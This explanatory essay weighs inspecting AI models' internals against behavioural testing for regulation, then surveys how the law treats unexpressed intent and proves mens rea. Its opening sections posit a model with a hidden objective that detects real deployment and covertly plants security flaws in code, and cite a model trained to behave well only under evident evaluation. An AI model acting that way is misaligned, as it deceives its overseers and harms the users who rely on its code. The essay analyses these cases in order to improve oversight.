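# Whether Audits of AI Internals Can Replace Behavioural Testing in Regulation

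## What would it mean to inspect an AI model instead of testing it?

Companies and regulators judge an AI model mainly by giving it questions or tasks and looking at what it does. Some researchers think this testing leaves out too much, because a model might behave well in every test and still have a dangerous tendency. They propose that someone outside the company should examine the numbers inside the model, where the tendency may leave a trace before it shows in behaviour. Whether this inspection could replace testing in regulation depends on what each method can establish and on what "replace" means.

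Suppose a company submits two models, A and B, to a regulator before release. Both write computer code, and both give the same good answers in every test. A is what it seems to be, but B has a hidden objective, which is a goal that a model pursues in some circumstances and does not reveal when asked or tested. B's goal is to keep access to its users' computers. It acts on this goal only after release, when the date or the files in its input show that it is working for a real customer, and it then plants small security flaws in the code it writes. What could the regulator learn from more tests, and what could it learn from inspecting the models' internals?

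### Models, weights and activations

A and B are language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It puts these lists through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every token that might come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It produces answers, computer code and commands to other software in this way.

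A model's internals are its weights and activations. The weights are the numbers that the model multiplies by and adds at each layer. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts them, using a vast quantity of text and many practice tasks, to bring the model's outputs closer to what the developer wants. After release, the weights normally stay the same for every user. The activations are the intermediate results the model computes while running, and they change with every input.

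Programmers do not write an objective into an AI model's weights, and nobody can simply read one off them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quotes a colleague's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and writes that people who look inside see vast matrices of billions of numbers. Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, has made part of this understandable. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million "features", patterns that each match a concept a person can recognise, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more features.

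If A and B run on the same software, and some future input would lead A to write good code and B to write sabotaged code, then their weights must differ. B's objective is already in its weights, in some form, on the day of the test, and this is the main attraction of looking inside. But any two separately trained models differ in billions of weights, mostly for harmless reasons, so knowing only that the weights differ doesn't help the regulator.

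### More tests, or a look inside

A behavioural test gives a model inputs and judges it only by its outputs and actions. The test may be a fixed set of exam questions, a simulated office in which the model can send messages and run programs, or "red-teaming", in which people try to provoke the model into misbehaving.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalises the regulator's position. Let P<sub>A</sub>(D) be the probability that a round of testing on A produces the record D, and P<sub>B</sub>(D) the same probability for B. If P<sub>A</sub>(D) = P<sub>B</sub>(D) for every possible record D, no rule based only on the record can tell the two models apart. Mathematically, this comes close to restating the assumption. The more substantive claim is that a model could satisfy the assumption through evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that someone is testing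 it. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation; it behaved differently when a prompt with the same meaning lacked them. Better disguised tests would have exposed that model, so it is an easier case than B.

More tests help only if one of them contains whatever triggers B. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates the odds. If ε is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, the chance that *m* independent tests all miss it is (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, and a tester who will accept a chance η of missing it needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a 95 per cent chance of finding it takes about three million tests. If no test input contains it, no number of tests will find it. This can happen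 without any deception by the model. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its makers test where snow is rare, but whose buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip. A careful tester would think to try the car in snow, but nobody outside knows what to try on B.

Testing is therefore better suited to showing that a model is dangerous than to showing that it is safe. A single act of sabotage would show the regulator that B is dangerous, and Santos-Grueiro notes that tests remain informative despite the formal result, because they catch failures and establish limits on how a model behaves under the conditions tried. But the regulator would like to say that A has no hidden objective. This is an absence claim, a claim that a model lacks some property. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that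 a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how inspecting a model's internals might work better than testing. An auditor worries that a chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it panders to its users' views, and so answers conservatives and liberals differently. With tests alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and compare them. But if a classifier with full access to the model's activations cannot tell which kind of user the model is talking to, the auditor has stronger grounds for thinking that the model will treat both alike, since it seems to have no information about the user's politics to act on. The same reasoning applies to B. If a model contained no trace of the difference between a test and real use, it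 could not behave well in one and badly in the other.

However, a classifier may fail to find information that is there. A, the harmless model, may well encode that a prompt looks like an exam without using that information, in which case finding it would not show which model is which.

An auditor who inspects a model's internals must still choose inputs. The weights are fixed, but activations exist only while the model runs on an input. If B's objective affects its activations only when the trigger is present, an auditor who never supplies the trigger will find no sign of the objective in them. Srivastava calculates how many samples an auditor with access to internals would need to estimate a model's risk after release, but that auditor is allowed to draw samples from real use, while the tester in the same paper is not. The number also depends on how well the auditor's instrument reads the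 model, and halving the instrument's quality quadruples the samples needed. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the problem of supporting credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public.

### Audits and levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that what the organisation states is accurate or that it meets a standard. This is broader than the common use of "audit" to mean examining a model's internals. An auditor may interview staff and check computer security, and may rely on behavioural tests alone to assess the model. In an audit of internals, someone other than the developer's own team draws conclusions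 about a model from its weights or activations. The tools for this include probes, which are simple classifiers that read one property from the activations, and activation patching, which replaces some activations to see whether the output changes.

An auditor's options depend on what the developer hands over. Casper and colleagues borrow three levels of access from software security and add a separate category for documents and data.

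| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Run more tests |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens, or some activations | See how near each model came to a different answer; look for signs of the objective in part of the internals |
| White-box | All weights and activations, the gradients (which show how a small change in one number would affect a result), and the freedom to train the model further | Search the whole model, alter it and watch what changes |
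| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, the developer's own test results | Look for whatever in training could have produced B's objective |

A developer can grant outside-the-box access alongside any of the other levels. If somebody at the company gave B its objective on purpose, the training data might reveal that objective sooner than any study of the weights would. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This partly answers the objection that inspection would leak trade secrets.

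Researchers do not yet agree on what "grey-box" access means. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs, prompts and records of a model's actions, but not to its internals. That access would not allow an audit of internals, whereas grey-box access as Casper and colleagues define it would allow a partial one. A statute that promised auditors grey-box access without defining it would therefore leave unclear whether they could inspect any of a model's internals.

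Some audit methods that require white-box access are still behavioural tests. An auditor with access to gradients can compute inputs that are likely to make a model fail, much faster than by guessing. An auditor who can train the model further can sometimes bring out abilities that the developer had tried to suppress. Both methods use the model's internals, but the auditor still judges the model by what it does. They are stronger behavioural tests, so part of the case for white-box access is a case for better testing. An audit is an inspection only when the auditor bases the verdict on the weights or activations themselves.

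Outsiders seldom get access to a model's internals at present. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that developers often limit external evaluators to black-box access and give them days when weeks would be more useful. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator who arrives after an incident. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust, and in January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level. Only at the highest level, which they consider not yet feasible, could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The regulator reviewing A and B therefore has to consider deception by the company as well as by a model.

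### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who say that inspection can or cannot replace testing may mean any of three things, and the two sides of the debate often mean different ones.

The boldest option is full replacement, in which the regulator would license models on the basis of an inspection and stop testing them for any purpose. Hardly anyone defends this. Even a perfect detector of hidden objectives would pass a model that wrote bad code through incompetence. Seth and Sankarapu, who want regulators to make more use of internal evidence, say that interpretability "cannot substitute wholesale today". Amodei comes closest to advocating replacement. He hopes for an eventual "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but he argued in the same essay that it was too early for governments to require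 one. A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he called for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. The core of that proposal is mandatory third-party testing for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and it does not separately require inspection of internals.

Sceptics nonetheless tend to argue against full replacement. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda calls interpretability "one tool among many, not a substitute" for a layered defence. Nanda wrote the piece to refute the idea that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, and later added a note conceding that Amodei does not explicitly claim this in his essay.

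A more modest proposal is to replace testing with inspection only for certain claims. The regulator would still test whether a model can help to build a weapon or treats job applicants unfairly, but would use inspection to determine whether it has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu divide the claims in roughly this way. They rate behavioural evidence as sufficient for showing that a capability is present and for setting bounds on bias, but insufficient for showing that hidden objectives or deception are absent. They say internal evidence is needed for that, but they do not think interpretability is mature enough to fill the gap on its own. To replace testing on such a claim, inspection would have to show that A has no hidden objective as well as detect the one in B.

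The third possibility is for the regulator to keep all its behavioural tests and require inspection as additional evidence. Most people who want models opened up have this in mind. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a short companion to the paper by Casper and colleagues, argues that rigorous evaluations should include white-box techniques, because good behaviour is more reassuring when one also knows that the reasons behind it are good. An inspection that caught B only half the time would still be useful as additional evidence, provided it did not flag A too often. Nanda accepts interpretability as part of such a mixture, so the technical disagreement is smaller than the papers' titles suggest. On whether the law should require inspection, Seth and Sankarapu want to begin with voluntary arrangements between developers and outside evaluators.

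The law's treatment of human minds is a natural comparison, because courts also have to judge actors whose purposes they cannot observe. The law has mostly managed by "structuring, coordinating, and constraining human conduct", as *Law-Following AI* puts it, and does not punish thoughts that nobody acts on. But criminal law also examines mens rea, the state of mind behind an act, and *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks what "intent" would mean for a model.

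## Why does the law punish conduct and not thoughts?

Criminal lawyers have a Latin maxim, *cogitationis poenam nemo patitur*, which means "nobody suffers punishment for a thought". "Thought" covers beliefs, desires, fantasies, and intentions that a person has not begun to carry out. Almost every writer on criminal law accepts the maxim, but they disagree about why it is right. Only some of their reasons depend on nobody being able to see into a mind.

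### The act requirement

Courts apply the maxim through the act requirement, the rule that criminal liability cannot rest on thought alone. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, a person is guilty only if liability rests on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or on a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. A man who hits his partner in his sleep is not guilty of assault, because he did not act voluntarily.

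Wallace-Wolf (2020), in *Mental Privacy*, imagines a man in a restaurant who writes on a napkin that he intends to attack a particular person with brass knuckles, and why. He leaves the napkin behind and the server gives it to the police. They now have good evidence of what he intends, but he has committed no crime. Possessing the brass knuckles would be a crime in some places, putting them on to make the attack could be an attempt, and asking a friend to attack instead would be solicitation. Prosecutors could charge him for any of these acts, but not for the intention alone.

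The requirement of a voluntary act is easy to meet, however. Sarch (2017), in *Who Cares What You Think?*, notes that a driver who falls asleep and kills someone has still acted voluntarily, by choosing to drive while very tired. So the rule must require more than just any voluntary act. In Sarch's example, Ted wants to bomb a mosque but has taken no steps towards it. A CIA agent pays him $10,000 not to, and he paints his fence instead, hating Muslims as much as ever. He paints it voluntarily and with a dreadful state of mind, yet no court would convict him. In a second version, Ted can't get explosives, so he sprays anti-Muslim slurs on a public building. He is guilty of vandalism, but his willingness to do something far worse doesn't make him guilty of anything more.

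Sarch concludes that criminal culpability depends on how much disregard for other people an action shows, not on how much the person has. This fits the cases well. But somebody who doubts the maxim will want to know why Ted's disregard has to show in his actions before the state may punish him for it.

### Could anyone prove it?

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, called a fixed intention to do an unlawful act "almost as heinous" as doing it. But he argued that a court may punish only what it can know, and no earthly court can "search the heart" or learn a person's intentions except as outward actions demonstrate them. A court therefore may not punish an intention that no outward action has demonstrated. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and historian of the criminal law, agreed. If every improper thought were a crime, he wrote in 1883, people would spend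 most of their lives trying one another for offences that "could never be proved".

The legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), points out that "outward actions" is ambiguous. If it includes speaking and writing, Blackstone's claim is true but trivial, because a perfectly hidden theft is just as impossible to prove as an intention its owner has never revealed. The man with the napkin has revealed his intention, so the claim protects him only if it means that nobody can prove an intention until its owner has done something to carry it out.

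Mendlow distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Executory evidence consists of acts a person does to fulfil an intention or make its fulfilment more likely, such as buying the brass knuckles. Expressive evidence, such as a confession, a diary entry, a remark to an accomplice or the napkin, reveals the intention without advancing it. An unexecuted intention by definition leaves no executory evidence, so Blackstone's argument works only if expressive evidence can never be good enough, and courts do not treat it that way.

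In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court considered a federal law against carjacking with intent to cause death or serious harm. It held that a conditional intention was enough, so a carjacker who hoped to hurt nobody but would kill if the driver resisted had the necessary intent. Holloway's accomplice testified that they planned to steal the cars without harming anyone, but that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". As far as Mendlow can tell, this testimony was the only proof of Holloway's intention. The case shows a court accepting proof of an intention that nobody had taken any step to carry out, though it is no precedent for punishing thought alone, because Holloway was convicted of an actual carjacking.

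Words can be better evidence of intent than deeds. The English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams described a man who walks up to a haystack, fills his pipe and lights a match. He may want to smoke or to burn the stack, and an observer can't tell which. A credible confession that he meant to burn it would remove the doubt. A defender of Blackstone could answer that the confession convinces us only because the man did light a match beside a haystack. Mendlow replies with the example of a friend who says she will meet you for lunch at noon. You believe her before she has set out, because she has usually done what she said she would. Her record is evidence that she intends to come, even though nothing in it is a step towards this lunch.

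This is a good argument against the claim that thoughts can never be proved, but a weaker one against the claim that they hardly ever can be. A suspect has far more reason to lie than a friend talking about lunch, and a man who describes a murder in detail may only be fantasising. Mendlow accepts that a crime of pure intention would be difficult to prove and that this is a reason not to create one. He cites Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, who opposed a rule that would make the first step towards a crime count as an attempt. Duff argued that with so little other evidence, the police would rely even more on confessions, and some would be false or the product of abuse. The problem would be worse for a crime of pure intention, which would not require even a first step.

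But poor evidence explains only why it is wrong to convict people whose intentions are uncertain. Sarch imagines a defendant who credibly admits to very bad attitudes, which removes the problem of proof, and still doubts that a court should punish him for them. Mendlow compares the argument from poor evidence to the argument that torture produces unreliable information, which is a good reason not to torture prisoners but isn't the main thing wrong with torture.

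### Do thoughts do harm?

Another common justification is that thoughts by themselves do little damage. It starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that the state may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. A thought harms others only if it leads to action, and many thoughts never do, since people abandon plans and most fantasies never become plans. So a thought alone carries too little risk to justify punishment.

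This seems right about fantasies. Mendlow, following Duff, observes that a fantasy is complete in itself. Someone who enjoys imagining a murder has not failed at anything if no murder follows. An intention, by contrast, is frustrated unless the person acts on it. A person who intends to kill is committed to watching for an opportunity, taking it when it comes, and doing nothing in the meantime that would rule it out. People also tend to stick to their decisions. Psychologists have found that people persist with projects they have already invested in, remember their past choices as better justified than they were, and trust evidence that confirms what they believe. Mendlow concludes that a settled intention to kill, in a competent person with the means, could be at least as dangerous as driving recklessly or possessing volatile explosives, both of which the state punishes even when no one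 is hurt.

He gives no figures for how often people who intend to kill go on to do it, and experiments on investments and everyday choices are weak evidence about murderers. But he is arguing against a rule without exceptions, so he needs only some intentions to be that dangerous. It is hard to deny that some are, since you would not be irrational to fear a capable person who had firmly decided to kill you.

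Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan defend the maxim by appealing to control. They argue that a person with a bad intention can end the risk by dropping it, and so is not culpable until he "unleashes" a risk that he no longer fully controls. Mendlow answers that giving up a settled intention is not like flipping a switch. Complete control also does not always excuse a person. Someone who steals the nuclear launch codes has done something the public may condemn, even if using them remains entirely up to him.

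Mendlow also thinks that a lethal intention can be wrong even when it poses no danger. A hopelessly incompetent plotter wrongs his intended victim by aiming at her death, and she could fairly demand that he give up the plan and apologise. Carrying out a crime is usually worse than intending it, as Blackstone said, since it takes "more obstinacy in wickedness". But a plan to murder is surely worse than many of the petty offences that the law punishes.

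### Privacy and the chance to change one's mind

H. L. A. Hart, the leading English legal philosopher of the last century, was more worried about how the police would enforce a law against intentions. They would have to find out what people intended before those people had done anything, which would mean "vast incursions into individual privacy and liberty". Hart thought no benefit from such a law could justify that intrusion.

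Mendlow finds it facile to argue that punishing thoughts would make life unbearable. Punishing every unkindness and petty betrayal would also make life unbearable, so legislators punish only the serious acts, and they could pick out the serious thoughts in the same way. This answers Stephen, who imagined a law against all improper thoughts, better than it answers Hart. A law against planning murder would threaten few people with punishment, but the police would still have to examine the minds of many innocent people to find the guilty ones.

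Hart's argument has a different weakness. It concerns the effects of a policy on everyone, so it gives legislators a reason not to punish thoughts but doesn't show that the state would wrong the person it punished. Nobody intruded on the man who left his napkin on the table, but most people would still think it unjust to convict him. The American philosopher Douglas Husak has written that he knows of no principled reason why overwhelming evidence of a firm criminal intention should not be enough for punishment.

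Duff argues that the state must treat its citizens as responsible agents who can respond to reasons. Someone who intends a crime but has not begun it can still change his mind, and punishing him now would treat him as someone who won't. So the state must leave him what lawyers call a *locus poenitentiae*, an opportunity to repent. Officials may argue with him or remind him of the penalty, but they may not punish him until he has begun the crime. Duff's argument would also explain why legislatures sometimes criminalise preparation but never mere intent. Someone punished for preparing has at least had time to reconsider between deciding and preparing.

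Mendlow objects that Duff assumes what he needs to prove, that forming the intention is not already a punishable wrong. Duff has suggested to him in reply that the state should wait for a "primary wrong", as opposed to something that is wrong only because of what it aims at. But the state punishes ordinary attempts, which are wrong largely because of what they aim at. Wallace-Wolf raises the same difficulty. A man about to throw a punch with brass knuckles could still stop. Duff says that such a man has "crossed the Rubicon" and is committed to the crime, but an intention is a commitment too. Duff gives a good reason to try persuasion first, but it is less clear what respect requires in a case Husak puts to him, where a man's friends have spent years trying to talk him out of a killing and failed.

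### Mendlow's argument from mental integrity

Mendlow wants a reason that would protect even an intention that is dangerous, wrongful and fully proved. His argument has two premises:

1. The state may punish a type of wrong only if it may, in principle, use force to stop wrongs of that type simply because they are wrong.
2. The state may never, even in principle, use force to stop a thought simply because the thought is wrong.
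3. Therefore the state may not punish thoughts.

Mendlow calls the premise about punishment and force the Enforceability Constraint. The police may take untaxed cigarettes out of a street seller's hand, or lead a bomb-maker out of his laboratory, and they need no justification beyond the fact that the person is committing a crime. The premise includes the words "in principle" because a court may sometimes punish a crime even though the police may not use the force needed to stop it. Suppose a chemist is making methamphetamine in a treehouse, and the police can stop him only by cutting down the tree, which would paralyse him. They may not do it, because he has a right not to be paralysed, but a court may still punish him, because he has no right to make methamphetamine. Mendlow argues that if the chemist did have that right, stopping him by force would violate it, and so would imposing terrible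 consequences on him afterwards.

The premise about thoughts rests on a right of mental integrity, a right to be free from direct and forcible manipulation of one's mind. Mendlow imagines a device that reliably detects malevolent intentions and surgically removes them without other damage. He thinks that using it on people merely because their intentions were wrong would violate this right, and that punishing them would do the same thing indirectly. He finds support in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on the private possession of obscene material and denied that government may "control men's minds". He offers only the beginning of an answer to the harder question of why the mind should have this protection when the police may seize a suspect's arm. He suggests that what is in a person's mind makes him who he is, far more than what he does.

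The right has limits. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed a state to forcibly medicate a seriously mentally ill prisoner if he was dangerous and the treatment was in his medical interest. Mendlow would let the police use a stun grenade to break a terrorist's concentration before he set off a bomb. He sees no barrier in principle to detaining people for their thoughts alone if nothing less would protect the public, though he doubts that any state could show this. But he rules out treating the thought as an offence. The right protects a mind more from alteration than from discovery, since he allows the police to question suspects about their intentions, follow them and keep them under surveillance.

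Mendlow argues that courts can still punish crimes that include a state of mind, as most serious crimes do, because they punish the action as a whole and not its mental part as a separate wrong. In a later essay, *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, he applies this principle to existing law and takes seriously the complaint that some terrorism and hate-crime statutes punish malevolent intentions while purporting to punish conduct.

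### Replies to Mendlow

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, another legal scholar, thinks Mendlow has the connection backwards. In the abstract reproduced in CrimProf Blog's *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (2019), he argues that the state may not forcibly stop an activity that it has no authority to penalise, so a power to control implies a power to punish, but not the reverse. A state could observe both scholars' principles, but only Mendlow's protects thought from punishment, because under Brennan-Marquez's the state might still be allowed to punish thoughts that it may not control.

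Brennan-Marquez also fears that the Enforceability Constraint would expand state power, because it implies that officials may directly control whatever they may punish. As a counterexample, he says the state may punish people for being under the influence of drugs but may never forcibly interrupt their intoxication. In *May the State Punish What It May Not Prevent?*, Mendlow (2020) calls the example dubious, denies that his principle encourages police violence, and says Brennan-Marquez has not addressed the moral argument for it. The example may be no more damaging to Mendlow's principle than the treehouse example, because if it is wrong to force an antidote on someone, the wrong may lie in the injection and not in ending the intoxication.

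Wallace-Wolf's more awkward case is failing to file a tax return. The crime is an omission, so the police have nothing to interrupt, and they may not hypnotise or frighten a taxpayer into filing. He also cites American free speech law, under which the government may sometimes punish a publication it could not have blocked in advance. Mendlow had anticipated this and pointed to a California case in which the court allowed a post-trial order against defamatory statements. Wallace-Wolf answers that the order was a civil remedy and covered only the repetition of statements already found defamatory. Failing to file a tax return does seem to be an exception to the Enforceability Constraint as a description of current law. Still, Mendlow could make an exception for crimes of pure omission without making one for thoughts.

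Wallace-Wolf's deeper objection is that the constraint, even if true, only links punishing thoughts to disrupting them and doesn't explain why the state may do neither. Similarly, if it is wrong to tax an activity one dollar, it is wrong to tax it two dollars, but this doesn't explain what is wrong with the one-dollar tax. The right of mental integrity is supposed to provide the explanation. But a tax on unpatriotic thoughts would also be wrong, even though it would leave people free to keep those thoughts as long as they paid. Wallace-Wolf infers that the right must rest on something more basic.

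He thinks this is the value of thinking, an argument he developed further in the journal article *Think Again* (2021). People have a fundamental moral interest in thinking. Part of thinking is believing and intending whatever seems warranted, even when it isn't, so punishing a belief or an intention punishes thinking itself. Wallace-Wolf adds that a threat of punishment cannot steer thought the way it steers action. A man who wonders whether vaccines are dangerous cannot choose in advance which answer will convince him, and the prospect of a fine is no evidence about vaccines. If one of the answers is a crime, he can stay safe only by not thinking about the question.

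This is persuasive for beliefs but more strained for intentions. Wallace-Wolf holds that a judgment about what to do is not complete until the person resolves to do it. He says thinking ends there, and does not continue into the act, because an act carries out a conclusion and does not help to reach it. But one could say much the same of an intention that somebody settled on weeks ago. His account does cover a harm that Mendlow's right largely leaves out. He argues that people need to think by themselves before they think with others, so exposing someone's thoughts too early can do harm even if nobody punishes or alters the thoughts.

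### Evidence, causation and rights

Blackstone's reason for the maxim depends on evidence of people's intentions being poor, and so does Duff's warning about confessions. Such reasons weaken as that evidence improves, and they would no longer apply if we could read minds perfectly.

The argument from harmlessness depends on the loose connection between having a thought and acting on it. Being able to read minds would not defeat this argument, because someone might know exactly what a man intended today and still not know whether he would go through with it. The argument fails only for thoughts that reliably lead to harm, and people would have to identify those by comparing other people's thoughts with their later actions.

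The arguments of Mendlow and Wallace-Wolf depend on the thinker's rights or interests, and would still apply if the evidence were perfect and the harm certain. Duff's main argument is of the same kind. He says that the state owes an intending criminal the chance to desist even when nobody has any real hope that he will take it, so the argument doesn't depend on predicting that people may change their minds. Hart's argument is partly about evidence and partly about privacy. Better instruments might solve the problem that intentions are hard to discover, but his objection to invading people's privacy would remain for anyone who has a claim to privacy.

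## How does the law prove a state of mind when it needs to?

A court may not punish a thought alone, but once a person has acted, their state of mind can decide whether they go to prison and for how long. Maoz and Yaffe (2015), in *What does recent neuroscience tell us about criminal responsibility?*, give the example of larceny. The guilty act is taking someone else's property without permission, and the guilty mind, or mens rea, is knowing one has no permission and intending to keep the property. A prosecutor has to prove both, even though a witness can only see the taking.

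### Four levels of fault

American courts used to describe the guilty mind with dozens of ill-defined terms, such as "malice aforethought" and "felonious intent". In 1962 the Model Penal Code replaced them with four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Kuersten and Medaglia (2021), in *Neuroscience and the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Categories*, trace these categories to existing criminal law and to everyday ways of talking about people, not to scientific psychology. By 1997, twenty-two states had adopted the scheme.

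Suppose a contractor blows up a condemned building and kills a woman sleeping inside. If he did it to kill her, he acted with purpose. If he only wanted to clear the site, but had watched her go in and was practically certain that she would die, he acted with knowledge. If he knew that homeless people often slept there and set off the charges without looking, he was reckless, because he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If it never occurred to him that someone might be inside, although there was bedding in the hallway and any careful contractor would have searched the building, he was negligent.

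The explosion and the death are the same in each case, but the penalties are very different. In Colorado, someone who kills knowingly can face sixteen to forty-eight years in prison, while someone who kills recklessly may serve no time, according to *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020).

Negligence is the exception, because the contractor can be guilty without having had any particular thought. The jury applies an objective standard, which compares his conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever he was thinking. But Brown argues in *Demystifying Mindreading for the Law* that jurors asked to look only at conduct will still infer what the defendant knew and noticed. They can hardly avoid doing so if they have to decide whether he should have foreseen the harm.

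### Inferring intent from conduct

Juries infer intent from what a person did and the circumstances in which he did it. Brown reasoned in much the same way when she caught her three-year-old son pinching the heads off lilies. He said it was an accident, but there were eight headless lilies in a row, and people don't generally make the same movement by accident eight times.

Justice Robert Jackson (1952), in *Morissette v. United States*, explained for the Supreme Court what proving a state of mind requires. Morissette went hunting on an Air Force bombing range and hauled away three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings, which he sold for $84. Prosecutors charged him with stealing government property. He said he had thought the casings were abandoned, but the trial judge would not let the jury consider this, ruling that a criminal intent was "presumed by his own act".

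The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that when a crime requires intent, the jury must decide from all the relevant evidence whether the defendant had it, and the judge may not tell jurors to presume it from a single act. Much of that evidence favoured Morissette. He had loaded and crushed the casings in daylight, in full view of passers-by, and he told investigators the whole story as soon as they asked. So a jury that infers intent from conduct has to consider much more than the charged act, and the other evidence may clear the defendant.

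Sometimes the circumstances leave a clear record. Jones and colleagues imagine a man who emails his neighbour to ask if he can borrow the neighbour's car. The neighbour has agreed about half the time in the past, but this time says no. The man is a knowing thief if he reads the reply and takes the car anyway, and a reckless one if he takes it without checking his email. He takes the car either way, but an investigator could tell the two cases apart by checking whether he had opened the message.

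Nobody knows how often real juries identify a defendant's state of mind correctly, because there is usually no independent record of it. Experimenters get round this by writing stories in which they fix the character's state of mind, and Kuersten and Medaglia review the results. When Francis Shen and colleagues asked people to choose between the Code's four categories and "blameless", about 50 per cent correctly identified knowing conduct and 40 per cent reckless conduct. Matthew Ginther and colleagues rewrote the definitions for *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), but the figures rose only to 53 and 47 per cent. In a later study with more detailed stories, they were 76 and 58 per cent. These scores are well above the 20 per cent that guessing would give, but they are poor for a distinction that can mean decades in prison. In another experiment, participants were more likely to find purpose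 where the facts did not support it if the harm was severe.

Legislators have sometimes avoided the problem by leaving the state of mind out of the offence. In an 1846 English case about adulterated tobacco, Baron Parke defended convicting a dealer who knew nothing of the adulteration. If officers had to prove knowledge in every case, he said, "they would be very seldom able to do so". Jackson describes how such offences multiplied with industry, traffic and the mass sale of food and drugs. He also justifies them on the grounds that the accused can usually prevent the violation with reasonable care and that the penalties are commonly small. He refused to extend this treatment to theft. But much safety regulation also leaves out the state of mind, and an official enforcing it may never need to find out what anyone was thinking.

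### Contracts and companies

In contract law, a person's private thoughts may not matter even when they are in dispute. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, Buchanan (1954) gave the judgment of Virginia's highest court on the sale of a 471.6-acre farm for $50,000. Zehmer had written out the agreement himself but claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement, explaining that a court must look to a person's "outward expression" and not to a "secret and unexpressed intention". Lucy believed, with good reason, that the sale was serious. Even perfect evidence that Zehmer was privately joking would not have changed the result, because the rule protects people who reasonably rely on what others say and do.

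Companies have no private thoughts, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay describe in *The Phantom Agent* how courts attribute intent to companies. A court can treat employees' actions and intentions in the course of their work as the company's own, and it can combine what different employees knew. If one engineer knows that a pipe is leaking and another knows that it carries poison, a court might find that the company knew it was leaking poison, even though no employee knew both facts.

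Gervais and Nay conclude that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, and that legal intent has never simply described what is in someone's mind. This fits companies and contracts better than it fits Morissette, whose guilt depended on what he believed about the casings. Attributing intent to a company determines who is responsible for a past leak but does little to predict the company's behaviour. A regulator looking for a hidden objective in an AI model wants to know what the model will do next.

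### Looking for knowledge in the brain

Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, tried to detect a legal state of mind directly. Three of the researchers, Jones, Montague and Yaffe, later explained the experiment to lawyers. The team put 40 people in a brain scanner and asked each of them 125 times whether they would carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. Each time, the participant saw a picture of one to five suitcases and would get one of them at random. Exactly one suitcase in each picture held "valuable content", which the researchers call contraband. If there was only one suitcase, a participant who chose to carry it knew that it held the contraband. If there were more, the risk was between 20 and 50 per cent, and the researchers classed a decision to carry as reckless.

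A picture of ten tunnels, some with guards in them, showed the chance of a search. Participants began each trial with an imaginary $6,000. They gained $2,000 for getting contraband through, lost $4,000 if the guards caught them with it, and lost $1,500 if they declined to carry a case. At the end they received, in real money, one per cent of the outcome of one randomly chosen trial.

The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which rises where brain cells are working harder. The team trained a classifier on scans labelled "knowing" or "reckless" and tested it on scans not used in training. For the 20 people who saw the guards before the suitcases, it was right 71 per cent of the time when distinguishing certainty from a 20 per cent risk. It did slightly better when the risk was 25 or 33 per cent. When the risk was 50 per cent, it was right 55.3 per cent of the time, which was not significantly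 better than chance. For the other 20 people, who saw the suitcases first, it was right only 32.1 per cent of the time when distinguishing certainty from a 20 per cent risk, which is strange because guessing would be right about half the time. Vilares and colleagues treat this as a failure to beat chance, and suggest that participants may have waited for all the information before working out the risks.

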